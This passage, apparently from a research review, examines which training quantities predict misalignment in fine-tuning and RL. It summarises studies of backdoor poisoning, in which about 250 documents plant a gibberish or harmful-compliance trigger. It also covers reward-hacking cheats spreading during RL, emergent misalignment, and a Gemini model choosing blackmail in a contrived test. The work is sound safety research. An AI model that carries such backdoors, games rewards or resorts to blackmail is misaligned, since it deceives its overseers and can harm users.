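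In an RL run, the other terms can be far larger, since KL also measures changes unrelated to cheating. Reichherzer and colleagues also held the prompt and the type of failure fixed, and created the intermediate models without any training.

KL still limits how far behaviour can change on the prompts used to measure it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* states that if the average KL is κ, the rate of any behaviour on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2), so a KL of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. In the paper's RL runs, the KL penalty applied to the context used in training, so the small KL values in the training log don't limit the unsafe rate in plain chat.

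### The number of bad examples or their share

Developers who audit training data usually report the share that is flawed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share or the number of flawed documents matters more. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

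The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a 22-fold difference. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

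In a further experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues tested combinations of the share of bad examples within a batch and how often such batches occurred. Bad examples were less effective when many were packed into each batch, so the model needed more of them. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on the bad data. If so, the best dose would be the number of updates that contain bad examples, which combines a count of examples with a count of steps.

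Whether this applies to cheating in RL is less clear. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they hardly counteract what the poisoned ones teach, although long training on clean text did slowly weaken the attack. In RL, environments that don't reward cheating can penalise the habit directly. In the selection model, the share of environments that reward cheating then determines whether it spreads. The number of harmful examples should be the better predictor for a habit that appears only in narrow circumstances, while their share should be better for a habit that the rest of training counteracts.

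Developers should probably record both the share and the number of episodes that reward a cheat, because the number can grow while the share stays constant. If the share is 0.1%, scaling up RL from 100,000 episodes to a million raises the number from 100 to 1,000.

Most experiments on misalignment can't separate the effect of the share of bad data from the effect of the number of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data for GPT-4o, they always used 6,000 examples in total, so 25% bad data also meant 1,500 bad examples. Adding the same 1,500 bad examples to either 4,500 or 45,000 good ones would show which measure predicts the result.

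### Forecasting from the training data

If the content of the data predicts behaviour better than the amount of training does, developers could estimate the risk before a run begins. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of such estimates from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would significantly increase that failure.

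Their best method used four signals: how often the failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, how strongly the dataset encouraged it, how broadly the dataset encouraged misbehaviour, and how often the model showed the failure before fine-tuning. A language model scored the two dataset signals by reading samples of each dataset. A simple formula, fitted to 12 weaker models, combined the four signals.

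On five stronger models and datasets held out from the fitting, the method scored 0.801, where 0.5 is chance. This means that, given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading language models that read examples and guessed scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or type of failure. The breadth score was especially useful, correlating at 0.79 with the number of failures that increased.

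This test counted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as failures. When Chen and colleagues used the signals to filter a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on such questions, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) ranks individual examples by how much they should damage a model's safety, then fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on five groups, from the riskiest to the safest. At every learning rate tested, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest, as the ranking predicted. But the learning rate strongly affected the size of that share. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it was only 13.9% even for the riskiest group, much lower than at higher learning rates.

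For a fixed dataset, how much a model has learned may predict misalignment better than how it was trained. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that misalignment usually increased with the logarithm of the fall in training loss, which fits its null result for learning-rate schedules. It also reports that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. Measuring this activity could help developers choose which questions to test most often.

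These results all concern supervised fine-tuning, where the full dataset exists in advance. In RL, the model writes its own training data, and what it writes changes as it learns. The closest equivalent to examining the dataset before training is to sample attempts from the starting model and count how many cheats the grader would reward. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, these counts predicted which cheat would spread first but not which would later take over.

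### What earlier training contributes

The seven candidates describe RL, but a model's behaviour also depends on the stages before it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems choose the aligned action. A second copy got the same amount of text in which they choose the misaligned action, and a third got neither. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

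On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In chat, the two midtrained copies usually scored about the same, but on one benchmark the copy trained on misaligned stories did better. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

Alignment in chat improved during RL on every evaluation except one about blackmail, and further RL had a larger effect than the choice of documents. Reward-seeking rose during the o3 run, which also lacked safety training, so one measure can apparently improve while another worsens as the same dose variable increases. The experiment had one run per condition and tested only one amount of midtraining data, 340 million tokens, which OpenAI notes may have been too little.

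For Gemini, RL may matter less than supervised fine-tuning. In 2026, Google DeepMind gave the pretrained base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a coding task that tempts the model to cheat, and 50,000 user prompts. The scores were very similar. If RL had little effect on these measures, no RL dose variable could predict much about them. But later training stages could also have had opposing effects that cancelled out, and the company limits its claim to Gemini.

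RL can also affect a model through its supervised fine-tuning data, because an earlier model trained with RL may have written the answers. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the new model kept the Gemini behaviors of choosing blackmail in a contrived test and doubting that the year was 2026. Both behaviors largely disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's dataset.

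The researchers then tried to trace the habits to particular examples. About 5% of the prompts involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to just these prompts with Olmo's removed most of the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for doubts about the year when they replaced or deleted prompts that mentioned dates. A developer who deleted suspicious examples would therefore record a lower dose of bad data and see nearly the same behaviour. Doubts about the year rose smoothly with the share of answers written by Gemini, while a small share was enough to produce much of the blackmail.

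### The same dose after a different history

Two models can score the same on a test and still respond differently to the next dose. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) showed this in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, using models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model towards a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, for different numbers of steps, then trained each copy in the opposite direction until its score was close to where it had begun. When they trained the copies on the original data again, those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster, although all the copies started this last stage with about the same score.

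This happened with safety, positive or negative sentiment, and emergent misalignment. A misaligned model that seems repaired may therefore become misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad data.

Huang and colleagues derive an equation for these changes that resembles the selection equation. If p is the share of aligned answers, then in simplified form

change in p ∝ p · (1 − p) · (rebound + drive)

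The drive depends on how closely the training data match the model's aligned answers compared with its misaligned ones. Earlier training can change both kinds of answer without changing p, so the same data can have a stronger effect the second time. Suppose two models start at 5% misalignment but, because their training histories differ, the log-odds rise by 0.01 per step in one and 0.03 in the other. The first reaches 50% after 294 steps and the second after 98.

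The rebound is a tendency to return towards the earlier state, and it is stronger when the model's answers are narrow. In the simplest version of the theory,

rebound = −p · N_aligned + (1 − p) · N_misaligned

where N is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It equals 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten. At p = 0.9 and N_misaligned = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 for a model that refuses with one fixed phrase and −0.08 for one with ten equally likely openings. In experiments on two models, those trained on less varied refusals did lose their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety score.

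Some apparent effects of training history may come from the data instead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on alternating good and bad financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

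This casts some doubt on claims that reversing misalignment is quick and lasting. It casts less doubt on the finding about relearning, because Huang and colleagues trained every copy on the same data in the last stage and varied only the length of the first stage. Neither group tested RL. If training history has similar effects in RL, developers could take a copy of each checkpoint, train it briefly on bad data and record how many steps it takes to misbehave. This would reveal a difference that an ordinary test of the checkpoint would miss.

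### The candidates compared

The table rates each candidate by the criteria for a good dose variable. It also includes the number of rewarded cheats, which was not among the original seven but has some of the best evidence that it predicts misbehaviour in new runs.

| Quantity | Measurable during the run? | Same meaning in different runs? | Can developers set it? | Predicts behaviour in new runs? |
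|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | Yes, if everyone counts it the same way | Only with the same recipe and starting model | Yes | Forecasts test scores later in a run; untested alone for misbehaviour |
| Gradient steps | Yes | No, since batch size and learning rate change what a step does | Yes | Not alone; two o3-mini copies diverged over the same steps |
| Outcome–process mix | Yes, from variation in reward within groups | Doubtful, since the mix can shift while the weights stay fixed | Yes, through the reward weights | Untested; one penalty made reasoning honest but did not stop cheating |
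| Environment diversity | The count is easy, but similarity is hard to measure | No | Yes | Helps with unfamiliar tasks; its effect on reward-seeking is untested |
| Episode horizon | Yes | Only if reports separate task length from optimisation horizon | Yes | Longer optimisation horizons led to hacks in small experiments; no forecasts |
| Autonomy granted | Partly, from permissions and checks | No common unit | Yes | No direct training experiment |
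| Distance from the start | Yes, by sampling | Not across tasks or methods | Indirectly | Moderate to good for forgetting; untested for habits learned in RL |
| Rewarded cheats | Only for cheats that developers can detect | Fairly well in one small set of experiments | Partly, by repairing graders | Predicted the first cheat to spread in all six new runs |
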